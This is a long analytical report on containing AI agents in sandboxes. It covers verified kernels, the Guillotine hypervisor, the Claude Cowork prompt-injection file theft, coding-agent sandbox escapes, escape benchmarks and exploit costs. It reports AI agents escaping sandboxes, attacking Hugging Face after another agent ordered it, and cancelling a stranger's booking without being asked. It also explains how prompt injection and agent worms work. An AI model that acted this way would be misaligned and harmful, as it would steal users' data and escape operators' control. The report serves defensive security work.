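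4. **Information flow.** The developers proved that the specification enforces security properties, including confidentiality. In slides from May 2013, NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation behind the work, presented a noninterference theorem for the C code as the first for a general-purpose kernel.

The proofs also rule out classes of common programming errors, according to seL4's website. These include buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Attacks on kernels often start with a buffer overflow.

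The proved program is very small; the 2013 theorem applied to 8,830 lines of C. An unsigned reference page, System Knowledge's *seL4 and capability kernels*, puts the effort at about 21 person-years and 400,000 lines of proof for roughly 10,000 lines of code. These figures are rough, but Amazon's engineers describe their own 330,000 lines as comparable in scale. At the same rate, proving Firecracker's 50,000 lines would take about 105 person-years, and proving QEMU's 1.4 million would take more than 2,900. Neither estimate includes the Linux kernel underneath.

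The developers are unusually open about what they have not proved. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* they write that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute". The main gaps are:

- **Hardware.** The processor must behave as the model describes. An older page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that works on seL4, adds that faults might remain in the code that manages the processor's caches and address tables.
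- **Assembly and boot code.** People review these parts by hand.
- **Devices.** Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. The 2013 theorem required users to turn DMA off. It also excluded interrupts, the signals by which devices ask for attention, and it did not allow changes to the communication channels between partitions. A sandbox with an ordinary network card would normally use both DMA and interrupts.
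- **Time.** The confidentiality proof covers storage channels inside the kernel, but not timing channels.

Not every property has been proved for every processor or configuration. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the proof of a multicore version as still in progress. That matters for cloud computing, where a single chip may have 192 cores.

Timing is probably the most serious gap for a sandbox that holds secrets. Sison (2026) reviews earlier attempts to make seL4 keep timing effects apart. The researchers' answer to whether an operating system could do this at all was "yes – and no". In *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024) assume that commodity hardware and operating systems cannot protect secrets from malicious code on the same machine. They argue that a processor with suitable support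 can provide verifiable timing isolation. A defender of the proof standard can therefore say that the gap can be closed, but only with new hardware as well as a better kernel.

### Verified isolation in a commercial cloud

One way to reduce the work is to verify only the code that enforces isolation. Li, Li and colleagues (2021, *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*) did this for KVM, the Linux hypervisor, which runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. They split KVM into a small core and a larger set of untrusted services, which let them establish security properties for the whole hypervisor by verifying the core alone.

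AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has applied a similar idea to a commercial product. It announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025, and InfoQ (2026) reported its general release in June 2026 on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 chip. Saidi, an AWS vice president, explains the design in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. The engine is a small part of the hypervisor and the only part that can reach customers' data. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it must send any operation that touches a customer's machine to the engine, which checks the request before carrying it out.

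AWS's engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust, which they chose partly because it makes proofs easier. They report having proved four things:

- No unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified operation does what its specification requires.
- The code never fails with a runtime error.
- It contains no memory errors such as buffer overflows.

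Even trivial cases need careful treatment. If the engine receives a request to switch on a virtual processor that is already running, the specification requires it to return a particular error code and leave everything else unchanged. The formal version of this rule, which Amazon Science reproduces, is long and complicated.

The proof is still incomplete. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), the December announcement, states that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations" and puts the models and proofs at 260,000 lines. By mid-2026 they had grown to 330,000 lines, but AWS described their coverage more narrowly. Saidi writes that they cover the core operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues also list power management and some error handling as covered, but leave the management of attached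 devices and the virtual interrupt controller to future work. The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly, whereas seL4's proof no longer relies on the compiler on supported processors.

AWS deals with some timing leaks through a separate design rule. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, different customers never share a processor's first two levels of cache or run threads on the same core complex. This removes the leaks that depend on sharing those resources, but it is not a proof that covers every timing channel.

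Almost all the evidence about the engine comes from Amazon. Saidi says the company plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until they do, a customer has to trust Amazon's account of what it proved, even though a computer checked each step.

The engine is nevertheless evidence that proved isolation can be used outside the laboratory, since it is always on for customers who rent a Graviton5 server. How much it helps with AI agents depends on whether each agent has its own virtual machine. The engine isolates virtual machines from one another, so an agent with its own virtual machine is contained by verified code. If a company runs fifty agents in containers inside one virtual machine, they share an ordinary Linux kernel, and the proof does not cover the separation between them.

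### Guillotine

Most sandboxes confine the commands a model issues, while the model itself runs elsewhere. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor that confines the model. The hypervisor is meant to hold a future AI that could threaten humanity and would study its sandbox for weaknesses.

The main idea is to run the model on its own processor cores with its own memory, and the hypervisor on different cores. No wiring connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. To use a network card or a disk, the model writes a request to a small shared area, and the hypervisor examines the request before acting on it. The hypervisor can also pause the model's cores, read their memory and prevent the model from creating new executable code. Separating the hardware removes many timing leaks because the model and the hypervisor no longer share the caches where such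 leaks arise.

The proposal also includes six levels of isolation, ending in the destruction of the machine:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model can receive any input and send any output through the monitored channels |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts or logs more of the traffic |
| Severed | The model loses all its channels, but its cores stay on for inspection |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and a mechanism disconnects the cables |
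| Decapitation | The mechanism damages the cables, so people must replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the equipment |

Seven administrators control the system. Three can vote to tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five, which makes it harder for a manipulative model to win over enough people. If the administrators' console and the hypervisor lose contact, the system goes offline automatically.

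Guillotine offers a design but no proof of containment. It recommends formally verifying the hypervisor and cites seL4 as evidence that this is possible. The parts that users must trust also include a misbehaviour detector, which the paper treats as a black box, and nobody has an exact definition of misbehaviour for it to apply. At the standard level, a harmful message can leave if the detector misses it, and cutting the cables afterwards will not bring it back. In Schwartau's terms, much of Guillotine reduces *R*, the time needed to respond, but it still depends on *D*, the time needed to notice.

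The hardware separation still helps meet the standard of proof. A hypervisor that shares no caches with the model, and shares only the small area of memory used for requests, can be simpler, and engineers trying to verify it would have fewer assumptions to justify.

### Does undecidability rule out containment?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (preprint 2016, journal article 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that strictly containing a superintelligence is impossible in theory. They assume that such a system would contain a program that can run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating that program, which they consider infeasible.

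The standard proof of such a result uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would do harm. For any program *P*, one can write a second program that simulates *P* harmlessly and does something harmful if *P* stops. The second program does harm exactly when *P* stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which means it cannot exist.

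The reasoning is valid, but it concerns predicting whether arbitrary programs will cause harm, which an isolation proof does not require. The seL4 developers had to show that the kernel responds safely to whatever an application does. If the second program runs in a correctly isolated virtual machine, the neighbouring machine's data is safe whether or not the program reaches its harmful step. Undecidability also does not prevent people from proving things about one particular program, such as a kernel of 8,830 lines.

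An imperfect checker can also be useful. It can reject every program it cannot show to be safe, though this means rejecting some harmless ones.

The argument is stronger when a sandbox lets output leave, because an agent's code or advice may do harm outside, and no general procedure can identify every harmful program among the agent's outputs. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore have a good argument against promising that a contained AI can do no harm, but a weak one against promising that it cannot read a neighboring machine's memory.

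### Wrong specifications, unproved parts and permitted traffic

The practical objections to requiring proof are stronger. Engineers can prove that code meets a specification and still find that the specification was wrong. The seL4 developers acknowledge that users may have expectations of the kernel that the proved properties do not cover. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave specifications to humans, with AI helping to find omissions, and they think some are easy to write. One of their examples is that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, but an attacker who logs in with an employee's stolen password satisfies that rule.

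Defenders can reply that reviewers have to read much less than the length of a proof suggests. In the Nitro work, a chain of proofs connects the detailed specifications to a higher-level description of the engine, and the proof assistant checks the connections. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the final security statement and the model of the machine, though automatic checks would not catch an error in either.

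A second objection concerns what the proof leaves out. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whom *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes at length, doubts that a "provably safe" advanced AI is feasible, because any such proof would rest on current physics and might lose its relevance when physics changes. He is talking about an entire AI in an unpredictable world, which is far harder to describe than a kernel. For a sandbox, the processor is a more likely source of trouble than new physics. In 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks, which use timing differences in a processor's caches to extract secrets. The seL4 confidentiality theorem remained true because it had never covered timing, but for the same reason it gave no assurance that secrets on an affected chip were safe.

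The defenders' best answer is that a proof leaves attackers fewer places to look for mistakes. An attacker in an ordinary container can search the whole Linux kernel, while one facing a verified kernel has to look in the hardware, the boot code and the other items on the list of assumptions, where reviewers know to look too. This is a real advantage, but the sandbox must still be judged by how hard it is to break. The proof rules out one set of attacks, so the sandbox's security then depends on how hard it is to break an assumption, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

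The hardest objection to answer is that isolation theorems deliberately exclude permitted traffic. Mulligan describes the Nitro confidentiality result as holding "up-to permitted flows" of information out of a virtual machine. The upload in the Claude Cowork attack was a permitted flow.

Lampson would use masking, in which the customer decides in advance what enters the channel. This works for a bill but less well for an AI agent, because a developer cannot write the agent's requests in advance without doing much of its job. Tegmark and Omohundro would have secure hardware check each action against formal rules before allowing it. Someone would then have to write a rule that distinguishes a legitimate upload from a theft, even though both may send the same file to the same address.

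## The case that permitted channels matter more than the boundary

Supporters of a third position cite the upload from Claude Cowork as their main evidence. They think an agent does most of its harm through access its operator gave it: the files it may read, the addresses it may contact and the accounts it may use. Neither spending more on the sandbox nor proving that it will hold restricts that access. They would rather put the effort into deciding what the agent may send and do.

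### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that become dangerous when one agent has all of them:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry stolen data

An attacker may then be able to get the data without breaking into anything, by leaving instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. The agent can collect the data and send it out itself.

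This works because a language model receives the user's request, web pages and tool output as a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it processes. Models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from, so they may obey a sentence in a stranger's document as they would one from the user. Willison named this "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command.

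An operator can combine these three capabilities without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, encourages users to mix tools from different sources. In 2025, GitHub's official MCP server supplied all three by itself. It could read public issues, which an attacker can file, access private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that carried that code out.

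Willison also listed 14 cases of such theft from AI products between April 2023 and February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which the data left. They did not make the model immune to the instructions, because nobody knows how to do that reliably. Some companies sell filters that they claim catch 95% of attacks, a rate Willison considers a failing grade in web security.

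The theft needs all three capabilities, so removing any one of them prevents it, but some are better to remove than others. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, hiding the credentials or blocking the outgoing request would have helped. Keeping untrusted web pages and documents away from the agent would not have, because the malicious instructions came through the legitimate user. Restricting communication also works when the model misbehaves without outside prompting.

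The combination describes only theft. An agent with no network connection can still delete its user's files or put a security flaw into the code it writes.

### How the files left Claude Cowork

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* made the leak public in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the same leak in Claude's chat service and described it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* in October 2025. Anthropic first closed his report as out of scope, then said on 30 October that this had been a process error. Eleven weeks later, Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported that the company had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

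A more capable model did not prevent the theft. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, PromptArmor demonstrated it first with Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, and then with Opus 4.5, its most capable at the time.

The proxy that enforced Cowork's allowlist checked only the destination of each request, so it let the uploads through to Anthropic's service. Each request to that service also carries a key that determines which customer account the request belongs to. The malicious file had supplied the attacker's key, which the proxy did not check.

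Anthropic repaired this by adding a proxy that intercepts traffic to its service and reads the credential as well as the address. The old and new rules were roughly:

- **Before:** allow the request if its destination is on the list.
- **After:** allow a request to Anthropic's service only if it also carries the token issued to this virtual machine for this session.

A request with anyone else's key now fails. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere for the agent.

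Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because that is the only place where a request's origin can be identified. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as any other customer's request. This placement probably has a drawback, since an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine's kernel might be able to interfere with the proxy.

The repair was also easier for Anthropic than it would be for most operators, because Anthropic issues the tokens and runs the service that receives them. A company whose agents use somebody else's file-storage service would need a proxy designed around how that service identifies accounts, and would have to update the proxy when the service changes.

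### What an allowlist entry grants

Anthropic's engineers used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. They now think of it as granting capabilities, since each entry lets the agent use every function it can reach at that address. For example, Anthropic's service was allowed so that Cowork could talk to its model, but this also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

Each address added to an allowlist can permit many functions. An operator who permits 20 addresses with 50 functions each has granted 1,000 functions, but has probably considered only 20 of them. If the operator permits a code-hosting site so that the agent can download a library, the agent may also be able to publish a repository or post a comment.

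An allowlist entry can grant even more access if the agent takes over the service it permits. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's July escape, in which models in a sandbox with no internet connection of its own reached the internet through an allowlisted package service that had one.

An operator who accepts this view would write each entry as permission for a specific action. "May download packages from this registry" is much narrower than "may contact this registry". Someone has to write and maintain these rules, though. Anthropic also warns that whoever runs a remote tool can change what it does at any time after a customer approves it.

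### Files that other programs trust

Files are a permitted channel too, just as network connections are, because a coding assistant writes files that other programs on the developer's machine read. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported seven ways to cross the sandbox boundary in four coding assistants: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent crossed without breaking the sandbox, by writing something that a trusted program outside it later ran, loaded or treated as safe.

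A code editor runs helper programs that look for the project's version of Python, check the project's history or start its routine tasks, and some project files specify what those helpers run. This was reasonable when one colleague wrote the files and another reviewed them, but if an agent can write them, the helpers may carry out its instructions with the developer's full rights.

| Weakness | What happened | Product | Vendor's response |
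|---|---|---|---|
| Project settings that work as code | A helper outside the sandbox ran what the agent had written | Cursor (three findings), Antigravity (one) | Cursor fixed all three; Google lowered the severity of its own |
| Rules that permit whatever they do not forbid | The rules overlooked features of macOS that could start programs outside the sandbox | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity |
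| Approval of commands by name | A command that the assistant treated as harmless could have harmful side effects | Codex | OpenAI fixed it and paid a bounty |
| Powerful local services | A background service did work that the sandbox barred the agent from doing itself | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed, according to Pillar |

Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid and praised the reports, but judged the flaws hard to exploit because an attack works only if the developer is first tricked or trusts a malicious repository. Google did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which relays a report by Neowin. Google's judgment may be optimistic, since developers often open strangers' repositories.

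Similar flaws have turned up elsewhere. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three cases in which Claude Code acted on material from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. The program now waits for that agreement. Willison describes an agent made by the data company Snowflake that also trusted a command by its name, a flaw since fixed. He says he does not trust lists of safe commands at all.

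Pillar Security, whose researchers wrote the seven reports, sells software that watches for these handovers between an agent and trusted programs. Their colleague Karliner (2026) argues in *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples* that if people found seven flaws by hand in several months, many more must exist. This argument helps sell Pillar's software, but the vendors confirmed the flaws, and it would be surprising if the researchers had found them all.

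Not all of the findings clearly count against better boundaries. The weakness in Antigravity's macOS rules was an ordinary boundary failure, which a sandbox that forbids everything by default would probably have avoided. The findings about project settings are better evidence that permitted channels matter more. Even a microVM or a verified hypervisor would not have helped if it shared the project folder with an editor on the host, because the editor would have read the same settings file.

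In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's security testers give two remedies for this. They consider it mandatory to stop the agent from writing to configuration files, wherever they are, and they recommend putting the whole development environment, including helpers, inside the sandbox. The second remedy moves the boundary outwards, so a defender of strong boundaries could argue that these cases only show the boundary was in the wrong place.

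### Keeping credentials out of reach

Giving the agent placeholders instead of real keys also fits this position, because it changes what the agent can misuse. In the hosted sandbox that Willison describes, the operator lists the addresses where each secret is valid, and any other address receives only a useless placeholder.

Cowork applies the same principle by keeping the user's credentials in the host's keychain and giving the virtual machine a token with reduced rights. Anthropic can cancel this token without affecting the user's own login. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) also wants credentials to expire when the task ends. It notes that a fixed database password and a reusable network key made the July breach of Hugging Face worse.

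The Cowork leak shows that protecting the user's keys is not enough. Those keys never left the keychain, but the attack succeeded because the attacker supplied their own. A proxy that inserts the right credential therefore also has to reject every other credential.

### Limiting authority by task and resource

Even an agent using the right credentials and the right service can do something its user never wanted. CoSAI describes an Australian case from August 2026 in which a consumer agent was booking a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it cancelled a stranger's without being asked. It used only the access it already had, so a stronger sandbox would have made no difference.

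The agent's permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservations it could change. CoSAI recommends that every permission specify who is acting, what action they may take, on which resource and under what conditions. For the gym, a permission might read "this agent, acting for Anna, may cancel Anna's own bookings until six o'clock today".

The same limits have to apply when an agent hands work to another agent, so the first agent must pass on only permissions that it has itself. Suppose an agent may read and write three code repositories, which gives it six permissions. If it starts a helper to review one repository, the helper needs only permission to read that repository. If the helper inherits all six permissions, an attacker who takes it over gains five that the task didn't require.

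Such limits work only if a system beyond the agent's reach checks every call. At the gym, the booking system should have done this, and the user could not fix it. An operator could check calls in a proxy instead, but the proxy would need to detect cancellations and determine whose booking each one affects. CoSAI advises refusing the request if the service at the other end cannot express the limit. If operators followed this strictly, their agents would probably lose access to many of the services that make them useful.

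### Separating instructions from data

A more ambitious remedy is to stop untrusted text from directing the agent at all. Willison quotes a 2025 paper on safe design patterns that recommends constraining an agent once it has read untrusted input, so that the input cannot trigger any consequential action. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published the same year, shows how this could work.

CaMeL divides the job between two models. One sees the user's request but not the untrusted text, and writes the plan as a short program. The other extracts information, such as a name or a date, from the untrusted text but has no tools. The software that runs the plan records where each piece of information came from and checks it against security rules before a tool uses it.

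Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address given in a colleague's email. Hidden instructions in the email cannot add a step to the plan, because the plan already exists and the model that wrote it never reads the email. They can still change the address that the second model extracts, so the rules must specify whether an address from that source may receive the report.

This protection makes the agent less flexible. An agent that must settle its plan before it reads anything untrusted is poorly suited to tasks where each step depends on the result of the last, as in most debugging. Someone also has to write the rules. Willison adds that only developers can build a design like CaMeL into a product, so it doesn't protect users who connect tools themselves. The only safe option he sees for them is to avoid the dangerous combination.

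### Green's prison gate and the obedient swarm

After the July escape at OpenAI, many security engineers said that the laboratories simply needed better sandboxes, while many alignment researchers replied that no sandbox would hold a sufficiently intelligent agent. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, weighs both views in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He agrees with the engineers on one point, that the laboratories have done containment so badly that nobody can yet tell whether the models or the infrastructure are to blame.

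But he does not think better sandboxes would be enough, because a useful agent needs information. He compares a sealed sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, through which visitors and packages pass all day. The walls still force the traffic through the gate, but security then depends on inspecting it. An OpenAI engineer whom Green quotes indicates the scale of the task, saying that a training environment may need hundreds of tools and that thousands of researchers keep changing the environments.

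Agents produce far more data than people can read, so other models will have to inspect it. Green thinks that an inspecting model must have at least some fraction of the agent's intelligence, and the operator must be able to trust it. Anyone who doubts that people can build a trustworthy model therefore gains little from using one as an inspector. He mentions, while warning not to make too much of it, that a model helping to review transcripts of the Hugging Face attack often adopted the attacking agent's point of view.

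This argument is convincing where the warden has to judge what a message means, but it applies less to checks that need no judgement. Cowork's new proxy, for example, compares one token with another, and a more capable agent cannot persuade it to accept the wrong one. The more an operator can reduce the permitted traffic to such checks, the less the sandbox depends on a warden.

Green worries about obedient agents rather than rebellious ones. During the summer's incidents, OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the messages changed what the recipients did. One agent had decided that attacking Hugging Face was "clearly unethical", but reversed itself when another posted an order to go ahead with a six-minute deadline. Green sees in this the two parts of a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine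 to machine: a message that takes over an agent, and an agent that passes the message on. Personal assistants that read email and shared documents could provide the same conditions, even if each one stays in its own sandbox. Green admires the design of Muse, Meta's personal agent, which keeps credentials away from the model and has components outside the sandbox that decide whether an action may go ahead, but he expects even Muse to be hit by such a worm eventually.

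Simple arithmetic from epidemiology shows what such a worm would need. If each infected agent passes the message to *n* others, and each of those obeys it with probability *q*, the worm grows when

*n* × *q* > 1

An infected agent would have to reach more than 1,000 others to keep a worm spreading at the 0.1% success rate that Anthropic measured for single prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7. At a 5% rate, it would need to reach only about 20, which it could do through one busy mailing list. The true rate might be higher than either, since an agent may trust a message from a fellow agent more than one from a stranger. Green reports that OpenAI has shown models will pass on self-copying injections, but he knows of no such worm outside the laboratory.

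### Narrower channels as one layer of a costly defence

A supporter of the cost standard can accept nearly all of this and still deny that it is a rival position. Narrowing a channel lowers the attacker's chance of success or increases the resources an attack requires, just as a stronger wall does. With a worm, reducing the number of agents that each agent can write to lowers *n*, and the outbreak dies out even though some messages still succeed. CoSAI treats egress control this way, listing it with isolation, logging and prompt patching among eleven measures that together are meant to make an escape require more resources and make any attempt visible.

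Controls on channels also depend on the boundary. An agent that broke out of Cowork's virtual machine could use the host's network connection, where no proxy would check its token, and might reach the keychain. The controls are also software, with flaws like any other. Anthropic found virtual machines, gVisor and Linux's system-call filter dependable across its products, and the part that failed was the proxy it wrote itself.

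That record can also support the opposite conclusion. Other people had tested the dependable parts for years, so the next month of engineering would have done more good on the proxy than on the boundary. This is consistent with the cost standard as long as the standard counts every route to the data. Cowork failed that standard in January because an attacker had to do little more than prepare a document and open an account, however hard it would have been to escape from the virtual machine.

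The proof standard is harder to apply to permitted channels. Engineers might well prove that a small proxy never forwards a request without the session's token, but not that the user wanted the files sent.

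## What an escape costs when the attacker is an AI agent

Controls on permitted traffic work only while the agent stays inside its sandbox, so the difficulty of breaking out still matters. An escape used to require mainly the time of skilled people, who are scarce and expensive and eventually give up. An AI agent replaces much of their work with computing time, and researchers have begun to measure how much an escape takes.

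### SandboxEscapeBench

The most direct measurement comes from SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark by Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each of its 18 tasks is a container with a deliberate weakness of a kind that security researchers had already documented. Four of the weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the settings or software of a single container, and six are in the Linux kernel. An expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5, largely by how long they would take a specialist. The easiest would take less than ten minutes and the hardest an hour or two.

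The agent was told that it was in a container and had to read a file on the host, but not which weakness to use. Nobody monitored it, so it did not need to hide its actions. Each model attempted each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

In these first tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in every run at levels 1 and 2 and in about 40% of runs at level 3. The main text reports no escapes at levels 4 and 5, but the full results list two by Opus 4.5 on one level-5 task. Many runs cost about $1.

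The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The trend is an average over very different weaknesses, and individual weaknesses may not follow it.

Within two months of publication, newer models had done so much better that Marchand and colleagues revised the paper. They gave these models up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget. The table shows how often four of the models escaped.

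| Difficulty | GPT-5 (2.5 million tokens) | Opus 4.5 (2.5 million) | GPT-5.5 (100 million) | Claude Mythos Preview (100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |

Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and initially released only to selected partners. The paper says it "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that it escaped at least once in every task, though its overall escape rate was 84%. It did much better at level 5 than at level 4. There are only five tasks at those two levels, but the result suggests that the hours a human expert needs are a poor guide to what an escape costs an AI.

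In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent broke it while attempting an exploit. The model might have escaped more often if the test environment had been less prone to crashing. But in a real attack, a crash would end the attempt and probably alert someone. At level 4, the model crashed the sandbox seven times and escaped three times, so an attacker relying on it there could expect more than two crashes per escape.

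The $1 figure does not apply to these longer runs. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites about $80 and ten hours for a run of 100 million tokens by Claude Opus 4.6. That run came from a different AISI test, a simulated attack on a company network, and the model completed 22 of 32 steps. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so the same run would cost around $400. At that price, a 30% success rate means about $1,300 per escape. This estimate is probably too high, since successful runs can stop early.

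### Well-configured sandboxes and virtual machines

The testers put a weakness in every SandboxEscapeBench container, so the benchmark measures how hard it is to exploit an operator's existing mistake, not how hard it is to escape from a well-configured container. Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, an article on the first results, notes that every escape used a known misconfiguration or a published flaw and that the tests found no new ones.

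Even specialists make such mistakes. While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had escaped by four unintended routes. Two used default login details that the testers had left on the surrounding virtual machine. The team closed all four, but an ordinary operator may not discover a mistake in time to fix it.

The benchmark also leaves out hypervisors, which the cost standard's supporters would normally recommend against a capable agent. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test of one. An engineer at this security company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of a QEMU virtual machine on his own Linux computer, and it did so three times:

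1. The model first used recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel.
2. The engineer installed every available update. The model then used flaws that were already public but whose fixes had not reached his Linux distribution, or that nobody had classed as security problems.
3. The engineer rebuilt QEMU and its supporting software from the latest source code. The model found new flaws, and SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* reports that it combined three of them with an older one that the distribution had yet to fix.

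The model worked for hours without help and backtracked when an approach failed. This is strong evidence that an ordinary, up-to-date virtual machine may not hold such an agent. But the evidence comes from one tester and one machine, and without the number of failed attempts or the amount spent, the three escapes don't show what an escape costs. QEMU also exposes far more code to the guest than a microVM does. The news site CyberInsider reports that Trail of Bits recommends Firecracker and similar systems designed for isolation, short running times for agents, and fast security updates.

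A few months earlier, Anthropic had less success against a different hypervisor, written in a language that prevents most memory errors. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview found a flaw that an attacker could easily use to crash the host, but the model could not turn it into a working escape. Both the target and the model differed from those in the Trail of Bits test, so the two results do not show which difference mattered more.

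### The price of a new flaw

Carlini and colleagues also published some of the few available figures on the cost of finding unknown flaws with AI. They ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000.

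After finding a flaw, an attacker must still build an exploit that uses it. The team gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws and asked it to choose the promising ones. It chose 40 and built working exploits for more than half of them. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. It gave an ordinary user root on the machine, but it required a permission that most well-secured machines disable.

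The model also found new flaws in the Linux kernel and combined them into nearly a dozen working attacks, which require the attacker to already be able to run programs on the machine. An agent in a container is in a similar position, although the container's system call filter may block access to some of the flawed code. In several thousand runs attacking the kernel from outside the machine, the model found flaws but could not exploit them because Linux's other protections stopped it.

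Later tests measured how often models could build a working exploit. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave models the details of 898 known flaws and two hours for each, with some of the usual protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%), and Opus 4.6 did so in 15 cases. In another test, on flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Mythos Preview gained control of the program in 21 of 41 cases.

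These costs are far below what attackers have paid for finished exploits. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), one buyer was reportedly offering up to $3 million for Chrome exploits in 2024 and $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits. But the comparison exaggerates the fall in price. The buyer wanted exclusive, reliable attacks on fully updated products, whereas the $2,000 exploit used flaws that developers had already fixed. Anthropic's figures also cover only computing costs, not the staff who set up the searches and checked the results.

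Even so, these amounts are small on RAND's scale of attacker budgets. A lone professional with $10,000 could pay for the $2,000 exploit, and a criminal syndicate with $1 million could pay for 50 searches like the one on OpenBSD. Such attackers may not have to wait long for a suitable model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No model before Mythos Preview had completed it.

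None of these figures is the price of a new escape from a carefully configured, fully updated sandbox. Anthropic's numbers show that the parts of such an attack have become cheap, and the Trail of Bits test shows that an agent can combine them. It is still unclear how many attempts fail for each one that works.

### How repeated attempts change the price

Failed attempts belong in the price of an escape. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* recommends a measure called cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is

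*c* / *p*

The table applies this to runs that cost $1 each. The last column shows what an attacker would have to spend for a 95% chance of at least one escape, assuming the runs are independent.

| Chance per run | Expected cost of an escape | Cost of a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2.50 | $6 |
| 1% | $100 | $299 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $2,995 |
| 0% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

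A sandbox that stops 999 attempts in 1,000 therefore adds only about $1,000 to the cost of a theft. By the inequality for when an attack pays, it protects only secrets worth less than $1,000 to the attacker, unless the attacker also fears discovery. The last row is the goal of the proof standard.

The 40% in the first row can mislead because it is an average over different containers. GPT-5 escaped in 14 of 15 runs on three of the seven level-3 tasks and never escaped on the other four. Opus 4.5 had the same results on the same tasks. An escape therefore cost about $1 for three of the containers. For the other four the cost is unknown, and an attacker could have spent far more than $2.50 without getting out.

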